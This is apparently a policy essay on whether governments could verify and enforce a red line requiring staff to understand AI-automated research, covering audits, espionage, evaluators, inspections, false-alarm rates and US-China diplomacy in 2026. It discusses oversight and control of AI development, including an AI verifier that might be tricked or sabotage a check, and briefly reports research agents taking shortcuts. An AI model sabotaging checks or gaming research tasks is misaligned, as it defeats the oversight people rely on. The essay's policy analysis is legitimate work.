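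The staff might also have seen the answers, since laboratories often remove changes one at a time to see what each contributes, and anyone could memorise those results. Auditors could instead ask staff to predict the effect of removing two changes together. Twelve changes make 66 pairs, and the laboratory probably won't have tried most of them. Predicting these effects also tests whether staff know how the changes depend on one another, which is what they are least likely to understand.

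Birch's staff could still pass. They knew that the new reward formula had raised every benchmark score, so they would correctly predict that removing it would lower the scores, but they still couldn't say what the formula rewards. People can make good predictions from experience with similar changes without being able to explain them. Auditors would have to ask about something the laboratory hadn't optimised, such as how often the model gives a careless answer when no grader can check it.

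A low score would be just as hard to interpret, because AI research surprises the people who do it. Before their experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict how the agents would perform. Most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Seven of eleven expected them to cherry-pick results, and a review of the agents' logs found the opposite tendency. The collaborators were knowledgeable, and these mistakes don't show that they had lost touch with the field.

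The laboratory's own staff could provide the baseline. Auditors could ask them to predict the effects of 40 changes proposed by people and 40 proposed by AI agents. If the staff were right about 31 of the first group and 22 of the second, they would be doing little better than guessing on the agents' work. A laboratory that can't predict what its agents' changes do has a problem, even if those changes might be subtler because people had already found the obvious ones.

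## Whether a rival state could tell that the line had been crossed

Comprehension audits, rebuilt experiments and prediction tests all need someone inside the laboratory. A rival government usually has no one there, or at best a spy, which leads to the objection that it could never tell whether a red line on human understanding had been crossed.

Courts regularly decide what a person knew, for instance whether a director knew about a fraud, so the objection goes too far if it means that nobody can prove what another person knows. But a court can summon witnesses and demand documents, and no government can do that to another country's engineers. A lack of understanding is also hard to detect by spying. An intelligence service can photograph a building or steal a plan, but it has no secret to steal if nobody at Birch knows what the extra terms in its reward formula do and nobody has noticed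 that they don't know.

### What outsiders can see

Computing power is the easiest of the three possible limits to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a country is keeping to a ban on some AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. He writes that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling. Running that many chips takes large buildings and a large power connection.

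Research is much harder to see than a full-size training run. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or their equivalent, to develop. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts, less than many electric showers. A rival that counted the chips in Birch's main data centre would still not see the small experiment that led Birch to adopt the formula.

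Automation leaves plenty of records, more than human understanding does, but they are stored on the company's own servers. Outsiders see the figures a company chooses to publish and can make guesses from its hiring.

| Limit on | What a rival might see from outside | What it could see only with access |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Buildings, power supply, chip purchases | What the chips are doing |
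| Automation | Published figures, hiring, remarks by staff | Agents' logs, who or what wrote each change |
| Human understanding | Remarks by staff, public failures | Review records, design documents, the people themselves |

Public remarks by staff are better evidence than they may seem. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that they barely read code or have lost track of their own work, and an analyst in Beijing can read these remarks for free. Lawsuits may provide more evidence. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro the state's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". China's laboratories work in a more closed system, so this kind of evidence would mostly count against American companies.

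### Four problems with watching a rival

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction has the same difficulty, because states can sabotage only the dangerous projects they can identify. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an August 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives four reasons why the United States and China would often misjudge which projects are dangerous. Three of these problems are worse for a red line on human understanding, and one is probably easier.

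**Misleading signs.** A country's chips and data centres may be a poor guide to how close it is to superintelligence, since better algorithms can matter as much. The commentary cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised American officials in January 2025. Chips are an even worse guide to understanding, because more chips tend to mean stronger models, but a laboratory with any number of chips can understand its work well or badly.

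A breakthrough could be over before a rival's analysts understand it. A red line on human understanding has an advantage here, because people will probably lose track of the research well before it runs at ten times its old pace. Governments would then have months to argue about a warning sign. The advantage disappears if Lin and colleagues are right that oversight looks healthy until it suddenly collapses.

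The commentary counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing leading models, each with some of its work spread over several places. Even two teams on the same corridor can differ in how well they understand the work. Birch's staff understood 99 of every 100 changes, so a spy on a team that understood its own changes would have reported no problem.

Spying on a rival to see how far it has got could provoke it, because such spying is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't teach anyone how to train a model, but the documents that show whether a team understands its reward formula also contain the formula. A government that caught a spy reading them would naturally assume theft.

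The commentary also expects states to spread false information that makes their programmes look less advanced. If the red line depended on human understanding, a state would instead want to exaggerate how well its engineers understand their systems. This is easy to do in documents, because AI agents can write the explanations.

A state can also cross the line gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this "salami slicing" and applies the term to automated research, where each new model speeds up the work slightly and no single step seems worth a confrontation. Human understanding of AI-built systems can slip just as gradually, so a rival would struggle to tell when to protest.

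### Intelligence gathering

Spying is the only way to gather evidence without the other state's permission. Scher suggests watching communications, money and hiring, and talking to people close to the researchers. Treaties can make some of this easier. The nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I, signed in 1972, to New START, allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and barred each from interfering with the other's.

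A rival state trying to learn whether a laboratory's staff understand their AI systems would probably gain most from stealing their internal messages. Staff can approve code without understanding it, but a message asking whether anyone remembers why a setting is there reveals a gap in their knowledge. People in healthy laboratories ask such questions too, so an analyst would need to know the field very well to tell an ordinary question from a worrying one.

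The government that collected this evidence would trust it more than anyone else would. It could rarely publish the evidence without exposing the source, so its allies would have to take its word and the accused state could deny everything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that in agreements with many members, countries with weak intelligence services could rely on those with strong ones. Few countries would be comfortable relying on another's intelligence for a charge as vague as "their engineers don't understand their work".

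### Interviews and whistleblowers

For most rules, a whistleblower is a better source than an interview, because he knows what his employer is hiding. Interviews may be better for a rule requiring human understanding, because people can reveal gaps in their understanding without meaning to. A whistleblower can report that his team has stopped reading its agents' work, but he can't report a gap he isn't aware of. In Bodkin and colleagues' fictional case, the team leader could not have reported his own mistake, which an auditor found only by asking to see the code.

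Interviews about understanding also depend less on honesty. Someone can lie when asked whether her laboratory has a secret data centre, and Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff. Lying convincingly won't help her explain a formula, though she could rehearse an explanation or hide a project altogether.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. It proposes holding the interviews on neutral ground, guaranteeing the safety of those who attend, and offering whistleblowers asylum. Scher also proposes paying whistleblowers. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The feasibility ratings are for verifying rules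 about what a laboratory does, but interviews about what its staff understand would face the same shortage of expert examiners as comprehension audits.

A laboratory could also make formal statements that its staff could contradict if they were false. Suppose Birch declares that somebody on its staff can explain every term in its reward. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees confidentially see some of their employer's claims, so that any of them could report a false one. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions sign such statements, which would make it harder for one manager to invent them.

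A government would probably listen to a defector from a rival laboratory, but would have to ask whether the rival had sent him or whether he wanted the reward. His own government would call him a traitor or a disgruntled employee. Interviews are more convincing to both sides if officials from both attend, although an engineer may say less with her own government in the room. Public reports from inside American companies are more credible, but speaking up may be risky there too. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, one of whom had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise on outside evaluators.

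### Evaluators inside the companies

That promise dates from September 2026, when Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work, with the aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

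According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk teams have. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

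Even METR has no access to Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks, because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. This exception matters for a red line on understanding, because an evaluator who can't see a model's design can't assess whether anybody understands it.

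OpenAI's arrangements, announced a month later, are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks on site. The assessors can't read the internal messaging system. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR to "imagine being an 'employee'" without it. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Apollo's terms do include a useful protection, since OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

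An earlier METR project comes closest to testing what a company knows about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with the dangers of AI systems doing research and development. The reviewers had a version of the report containing five passages that the public can't see, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They checked whether the argument was sound but did not examine the people who had approved particular changes.

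A regulator in Washington might accept METR's word on all this, but a ministry in Beijing would have little reason to. METR is an American organisation, Anthropic invited it in, and some of its conclusions rest on evidence that no Chinese official may see. American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese evaluator at DeepSeek. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside big banks. It admits that the parallel is imperfect, and one large difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

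A rival could still learn something from such reports if they were unfavourable. It could believe these more easily than favourable ones, because a company gains nothing by letting an evaluator announce that its staff can't explain their work. If every published report were favourable, the rival would learn very little.

### Joint inspection

Governments could instead send their own inspectors. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let one state demand a "challenge inspection" when it suspects another. The United States and China would each also be expected to keep up an independent effort and rely on its own analysis, with support from the treaty's technical body. Scher would add full-time auditors at the companies most likely to break the rules, and points out that American nuclear plants have had resident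 government inspectors since 1978.

Inspection is the only route whose results both governments might trust, and only if each had chosen some of the inspectors. Grading an explanation of a reward formula takes more judgement than counting missile silos, so two inspectors can hear the same explanation and grade it differently, particularly if one of them works for the laboratory's rival.

Inspections also last only as long as they have political support. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) regards START, the 1991 nuclear treaty with a detailed inspection system, as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement on AI. Its successor, New START, was still in force when Russia announced that it was suspending its participation and accused the United States of breaking the rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) separates the question of whether states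 would accept the necessary monitoring from the question of whether it would work.

The cost of monitoring also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. Cooperation lasts as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from the pause. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up with the leader faster each month, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, the agreement holds for 18.9 months, or 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, and a pause differs from a red line on understanding. But audits that need 45 expert hours for each piece of work are expensive, and the model gives some reason to think that expensive monitoring shortens an agreement's life.

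### Showing understanding without giving away the recipe

Testing whether people understand an AI system can reveal how to build it, whereas a missile inspector can count silos without learning how to build a missile. To show that they understand their reward formula, Birch's staff would have to explain what each term rewards, why they added it and what went wrong with the versions they rejected. A competent examiner could then use the formula in their own country's work. The better the staff understand their work, the more they would reveal, so a laboratory that honestly claims to understand its work has more to lose from the examination than one whose staff understand little.

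*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests confining interviews to a narrow scope that both sides have agreed on. That works for a question such as "have you trained a model above this size?", but it works badly for testing whether people understand a model, because auditors find gaps in understanding by asking follow-up questions that nobody planned.

Another option is a neutral examiner, perhaps from a third country, who hears the full explanation and reports only pass or fail, which would reveal very little of the recipe. But the accusing government would have to trust the examiner completely, and after a "fail" it wouldn't know whether the gap in understanding was in the reward formula or in a filter for duplicated web pages. The laboratory would worry about what the examiner remembered, since most people with the expertise could later take a job with a competitor. OpenAI's *Our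 first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules for assessors, but a treaty would need much stricter rules.

Some researchers would leave verification to an AI system that both sides have checked. Scher describes one that reads a company's code and reports only whether the code breaks the rules, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects tools of this general kind within one to four years. Scher warns that somebody would have to make sure the system couldn't be tricked and wasn't sabotaging the check. It would also be a strange way to enforce this red line, because governments would be trusting an AI system to tell them whether people still understood AI systems.

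The Chemical Weapons Convention offers the most developed compromise. Chemical companies have trade secrets too, so its rules on challenge inspections allow "managed access". The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether a listed chemical is present, and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to enter. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way.

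Some of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules would transfer well. Inspectors could choose which pieces of research to examine, so that the laboratory couldn't prepare one for show, and staff could hide everything unrelated to that choice. The rule on samples would not transfer. A chemist can test for nerve agent without learning the formula of a company's new paint, but nobody has a way to test whether people understand a piece of research without seeing the research. The treaty also provides less practical experience than it appears to, because no state has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection, as Scher notes.

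Asking about an older model might work better than hiding sensitive details of the current one during an inspection. A laboratory could agree to answer questions about how it built its previous model, since competitors will have partly worked that out by then. Its rivals would learn whether people understood that model, but would have to guess whether people still understood the next one.

### How often an alarm would be right

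Suppose some combination of these routes gives a government a test that catches 80% of the rival projects that have crossed the line and wrongly flags 10% of those that haven't. These rates are probably generous, since the auditors in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise accused all three innocent models.

If 50 of 1,000 projects (5%) have crossed the line, the test flags 40 of them and 95 of the other 950, so about 30% of its 135 alarms are right. If only 10 (1%) have crossed, it flags 8 of them and 99 of the other 990, and about 7% of its alarms are right.

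In general, if *b* is the share of projects that have crossed the line, *s* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is right is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

| Projects that have crossed the line | Correct alarms per 1,000 projects | False alarms per 1,000 projects | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
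| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

Most alarms in the first two rows are false because compliant projects far outnumber violating ones. No government watches 1,000 projects, but the same problem arises on a realistic scale. A government that checked ten rival projects every three months would run 40 tests a year and get about four false alarms even if all ten projects complied.

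Attacking after every alarm would therefore be indefensible at these rates. With 5% of projects over the line, 95 of the 135 attacks would hit a laboratory that had not crossed it, and the country attacked would know that. AI Frontiers describes how sabotage over a misread sign could bring retaliation and escalate the conflict. The United States and Britain acted on a false alarm in 2003, when they invaded Iraq partly because of intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

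An alarm could more sensibly lead to a second test. If that test has the same accuracy and makes independent mistakes, it will confirm 32 of the 40 correct alarms and 9.5 of the 95 false ones, so a double alarm is right 77% of the time. Requiring a third alarm would raise this to 96%, but the government would then catch only about half of the projects that had crossed the line. These figures hold only if the tests are independent. A stolen message and a defector's story, for example, are a single piece of evidence if the defector wrote the message.

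*Refining MAIM* identifies a circular problem. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will push rivals to accept inspections, but the threat is credible only if a state can tell when its rival has crossed the line. With a line like this one, it can't tell without inspections.

A state that believes a missed violation could be fatal will accept more false alarms to catch nearly every violation, which makes each alarm less reliable. If 5% of projects had crossed the line, and the state's test caught 95% of those but also flagged 30% of innocent projects, only 14% of its alarms would be correct.

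The last row of the table looks more encouraging because nine alarms in ten would be right, but in that row half of all projects would be over the line. Surveys of software teams make this seem possible. A government raising the alarm could then hardly assume that its own laboratories had not crossed the line.

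## What states could do when the line is crossed

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. A government that was fairly sure a rival's laboratory no longer understood its own work would threaten an attack. That makes sense only if the threat makes laboratories more careful.

### Whether a threat could work

Deterrence means making an action less attractive by threatening consequences for whoever takes it. MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed, using American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as an example. The table shows how the conditions apply to that case.

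| Condition | In the case of Taiwan |
|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line | China can't take the island by force without attacking it |
| The other side can monitor the line | Satellites would show an invasion fleet gathering |
| States can communicate the line clearly | Everyone knows what an invasion is |
| The threatened response is possible | The United States has the ships and aircraft to intervene |
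| The will to respond is believable | Beijing has to think Washington would accept the losses |
| The cost outweighs the gain | War and sanctions would have to hurt China more than the island is worth to it |
| The other side weighs costs and benefits | China's leaders take these costs into account |

Monitoring is the biggest weakness of a red line on human understanding, because a rival can hardly detect a loss of understanding without inspections. The line also fails the first condition, because a country could dominate its rivals, or lose control of a model, without crossing it.

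The line is easy to communicate, since any minister can understand that someone on the staff must be able to explain each important change. But while a government knows whether it has launched an invasion, it may not know whether its laboratories understand their work. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if talks fail to settle what is unacceptable, a state can escalate early to show a rival that it has crossed a line. If the escalation were sabotage, a government that sincerely believed its engineers understood their work would take it for an unprovoked attack.

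MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good version if something goes wrong. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. In the war games the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept going at a slower pace.

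Delay from sabotage is less of a drawback for this line, because a laboratory that has lost track of its work needs time to understand it. Suppose nobody can explain 2,100 changes, and the staff can learn 300 a week. A seven-week delay would be enough if they spent it studying and their agents made no new changes. But after a failed training run, the staff are more likely to rush to repair it with their agents' help. They would also have to work out which faults the saboteur caused, so they might end up understanding less than before.

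If a state threatened to bomb a data centre because some engineers couldn't explain a reward formula, few people would believe it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to accept sabotage more readily as they grasp the danger of superintelligence, but their example is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation, which is far more alarming than one unexplained formula. A threat to demand an examination is easier to believe, because a state would lose little by carrying it out.

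Deterring a state from crossing a line on understanding might take a smaller threat than deterring one that hopes for permanent dominance. MIRI thinks the threat of a delay won't deter a state with that hope, so its rivals would have to threaten other things it values, with more risk of a wider conflict. By contrast, a state that skips the work of understanding gains only some speed and raises its own risk of an accident.

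How small the penalty can be depends on the evidence. In the earlier example with a 0.5% chance of an accident, a country gained 5 points on average by skipping the work. Suppose it loses *P* points whenever a rival's test flags it. If the test catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 10% of countries that comply, skipping the work raises the expected penalty from 0.1*P* to 0.8*P*. The threat deters if this increase of 0.7*P* is more than 5, so *P* must be above about 7.

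With a worse test, which catches 50% and wrongly flags 30%, 0.2*P* must be more than 5, so *P* must be above 25. A country that complied fully would then lose more than 7.5 points on average to false alarms. Since each country would lose 10 if neither did the work, the agreement would hardly be worth having. When the evidence is weak, the penalty has to be harsher, but it is also harder to justify. Governments would do better to choose responses that improve the evidence.

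### Neglect and repair

MIRI's last condition, that the other side weighs costs and benefits, assumes that somebody makes a choice, as a state does when it invades a neighbour or tests a missile. At Birch, the invented laboratory with the unexplained reward formula, nobody chose to stop understanding the formula. The team was busy, the scores were going up, and nobody asked how it worked. Understanding also fades gradually, so there may never be a moment when somebody has to decide.

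A government can't weigh the consequences of a lapse it doesn't know about, but a threat could still persuade it to check for one, much as the prospect of a fine persuades factory owners to inspect their machines. The threat would then work mainly by making governments examine their own laboratories, which they can do far better than their rivals can.

Loss of understanding is also unusual because people can repair it. A country can't undo a missile test, but Birch's staff could find out what the extra terms reward, or remove them and train the model again. If Birch had already published its model's parameters, however, explaining the formula wouldn't bring back the copies, and researchers whose skills had faded over several years couldn't recover them in a few weeks. A sensible response would therefore come early and end when the staff could explain their work again.

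### Milder responses

Governments have several options short of sabotage. The table sets them beside it, with the likely cost of acting on a false alarm.

| Response | Cost if the alarm was false | Effect on understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the other government and ask for an answer | An awkward exchange, and perhaps a source exposed | The laboratory learns where to look |
| Joint examination of the staff | Some hours of work and some trade secrets | Finds the gap, if there is one |
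| Pause until the staff can explain the work | Weeks of delay | Gives people time to catch up |
| Trade or chip measures | Losses for uninvolved companies, and retaliation | None directly |
| Sabotage | An attack on an innocent laboratory | Probably harmful |

Notification and joint examination suit weak evidence. If only about 30% of alarms are right, as in the earlier calculation, an alarm is a good reason to ask questions but a poor reason to do damage. Notification would work best if it were specific enough for the other government to check, such as "we think Birch changed its reward formula in March and can't say why it works." A general complaint like "we think your laboratories are careless" would be easier to deny.

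A pause needs stronger grounds, such as a failed examination. It could also follow a government's refusal to admit examiners, as it does in comprehension audits, without anyone having to prove that the laboratory had lost track of its work. A state could demand one examination after another to slow a rival down, so an agreement would have to limit the number, perhaps to four a year for each side.

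Familiar trade and chip measures are poorly suited to this purpose. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for other reasons, so it has less left to threaten. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that two days before President Trump arrived in Shenzhen in November 2026, Washington tightened the controls again to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China can also withhold gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American industry needs.

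If Washington accused Chinese engineers of not understanding their work, Beijing would probably see the charge as an excuse for more restrictions. Those restrictions also wouldn't teach anybody what a formula rewards. Washington could instead offer to relax some chip controls for laboratories that accept examinations. But extra chips would help those laboratories catch up, and many American officials care more about preventing that.

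### Why a state might hide a lapse

Suppose a government discovers that one of its laboratories has trained a model with a formula nobody can explain. The government loses 20 points if its rival learns of the lapse, and there is a 50% chance that the rival finds out without being told. Reporting the lapse therefore loses 20 points, while staying silent loses 10 on average. The government will report only if the penalty for an admitted lapse is less than half the penalty for a hidden one that is discovered. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the penalty for an admitted lapse would have to be less than a tenth as large.

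A government could also have the laboratory repair the gap quietly. This would restore understanding, but other laboratories using a similar formula wouldn't hear about the problem, and a government trying to keep the secret couldn't easily bring in outside experts.

Nuclear safety offers a precedent. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before Moscow announced the accident. That September, governments adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries quickly of a nuclear accident and one on helping the country where it happened. Other countries can often detect a nuclear accident that a government is hiding, because radiation drifts across borders. They would have no such signal if a laboratory's staff no longer understood its work, so they would depend more on voluntary reports and have more reason to reward them.

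Other states might help most by giving the laboratory time. A laboratory that pauses to study its own work falls behind, so a rival could offer to hold back similar work for the same few weeks. This would slow the rival and invite fraud, because a country that was losing the race could invent a lapse to make the leader stop. Sharing tools for comparing models, or experts to help with the repair, would demand less of the rival and be harder to exploit.

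Bodkin and colleagues face the same problem inside a company. They want audit meetings to resemble blameless postmortems, which examine what went wrong without looking for a culprit. Contributors see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. People can be honest because a failure has consequences for the work, not for them.

States could copy part of this. A government that reported a gap would face no sanctions or public accusation, but the affected work would stop until the staff had learned what they were missing. A government that hid one would face much harsher consequences. The accused state could also correct a draft before others read it. But states can't copy the role of the employer, who has authority over both the auditors and the engineers and can promise that nobody will suffer for an honest answer. A rival government has no such authority and may hope to gain from the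 failure, which its newspapers would certainly report.

### A combined rule

MIRI concludes that deterrence needs earlier lines that outsiders can monitor more easily, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. It would use such lines to prevent advanced AI altogether. Governments that don't want to go that far could instead use chip counts to decide which projects to examine.

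A hypothetical rule might require any project with more than 10,000 leading AI chips to register. Examiners chosen by both governments would question its staff several times a year, starting with the most important changes, such as changes to the training reward. If nobody could explain a change, the laboratory would have to stop using it, and any model that depends on it, until somebody could. Refusing an examination would count as failing it.

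Alder is an invented laboratory whose staff can explain everything its agents write. It has 50,000 chips, as does Birch, the second invented case. Cedar, the third, is a start-up with 200 chips whose agents do nearly everything and whose founders no longer read any of the agents' work.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 50,000 | 200 |
| Share of changes written by agents | 90% | 30% | 95% |
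| Can the staff explain the important changes? | Yes | Not the reward formula | No |
| Ban on projects above 10,000 chips | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
| 50% limit on automation | Stopped | Allowed | Stopped |
| Line on understanding alone | Allowed | Paused | Paused, if anyone finds out |
| Combined rule | Examined, then allowed | Examined, then paused | Not examined |

A rival can use the count of chips to decide where to look. It could find Alder and Birch from their buildings and power supply, and it wouldn't need to guess whether either still understood its own work. If the two countries had 12 such projects between them, and each needed the 1,000 auditor hours that Bodkin and colleagues estimate for a three-month trial, the examinations would take about 23 people working full time. Extending the duty to every company like Cedar would take thousands of people. Counting chips also replaces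 a hidden failing with a visible one, because everyone can see when a registered project turns its examiners away.

The examination distinguishes Alder from Birch, which a chip count can't do. It also gives the pause an end point, since Birch can resume as soon as it has explained or removed the formula. Finally, it gives Alder a reason to keep its staff reading.

The example uses chips as the trigger because a 50% automation threshold would have sent the examiners to Alder and Cedar but missed Birch. States could examine any project that has many chips or relies heavily on agents, but only the chips are visible from outside.

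Leaving Cedar alone creates a gap, because small experiments can produce important methods. Cedar might invent a dangerous reward formula on its 200 chips, and under the rule, examiners could ask what the formula rewards only if a larger laboratory adopted it. Bodkin and colleagues accept a similar gap, conceding that secret projects could escape their audits. But they point out that leading-edge AI research needs a great deal of computing power, which companies track.

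The rule has other weaknesses. Chips become more useful as software improves, so a threshold that covers the right projects this year may be too high in two years. A company could divide a project between several sites with 9,000 chips each. Birch could also keep its chips busy serving customers during a pause. Satellite images wouldn't show whether it had stopped using the formula, so inspectors would have to stay. A government that feared domination would still want a cap on computing power.

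Bodkin and colleagues also expect laboratories that are racing against each other to weaken their own audits, and they think the strongest protection is binding outside rules for all the competitors. If the competitors are in different countries, such rules require an agreement between governments.

### Diplomacy up to December 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It warned that people would find it harder to keep meaningful control of AI, but didn't mention human understanding of AI research. By early December 2026, governments had announced no agreement on red lines.

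The United States and China have already discussed AI with each other. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held an AI dialogue in September 2026 while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

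After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments published separate accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but both said they would use it to exchange views on risks and benefits and announced a channel for reporting incidents.

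Lee (2026), a law professor at Seoul National University, sees emergency communication as perhaps the minimum that countries can agree on for now, but notes that nobody has said which incidents would trigger a message or what the two sides would tell each other. A government could use the channel to report a suspicion that a laboratory does not understand its AI. However, the word "incident" suggests that something has already gone wrong, and nothing has visibly gone wrong at Birch.

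On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That phrase is the closest any official has come to the subject in these talks. It could cover researchers who no longer follow their agents' work, but Bessent didn't say so.

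The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent then announced the understanding about human involvement in military decisions. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't mention this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

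EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global AI rules at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in the same city. A day later he told journalists that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. The two men were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

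The most detailed text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary American agreement that Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method.

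The accord covers models during training as well as after release, so it applies to more of what happens inside a laboratory than most safety rules do. But the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) is about whether models behave as intended and whether the controls on them work. It doesn't mention human oversight of AI research or what the staff understand.

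On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those auditors could ask researchers to explain what they had approved, but the accord does not require companies to allow this.
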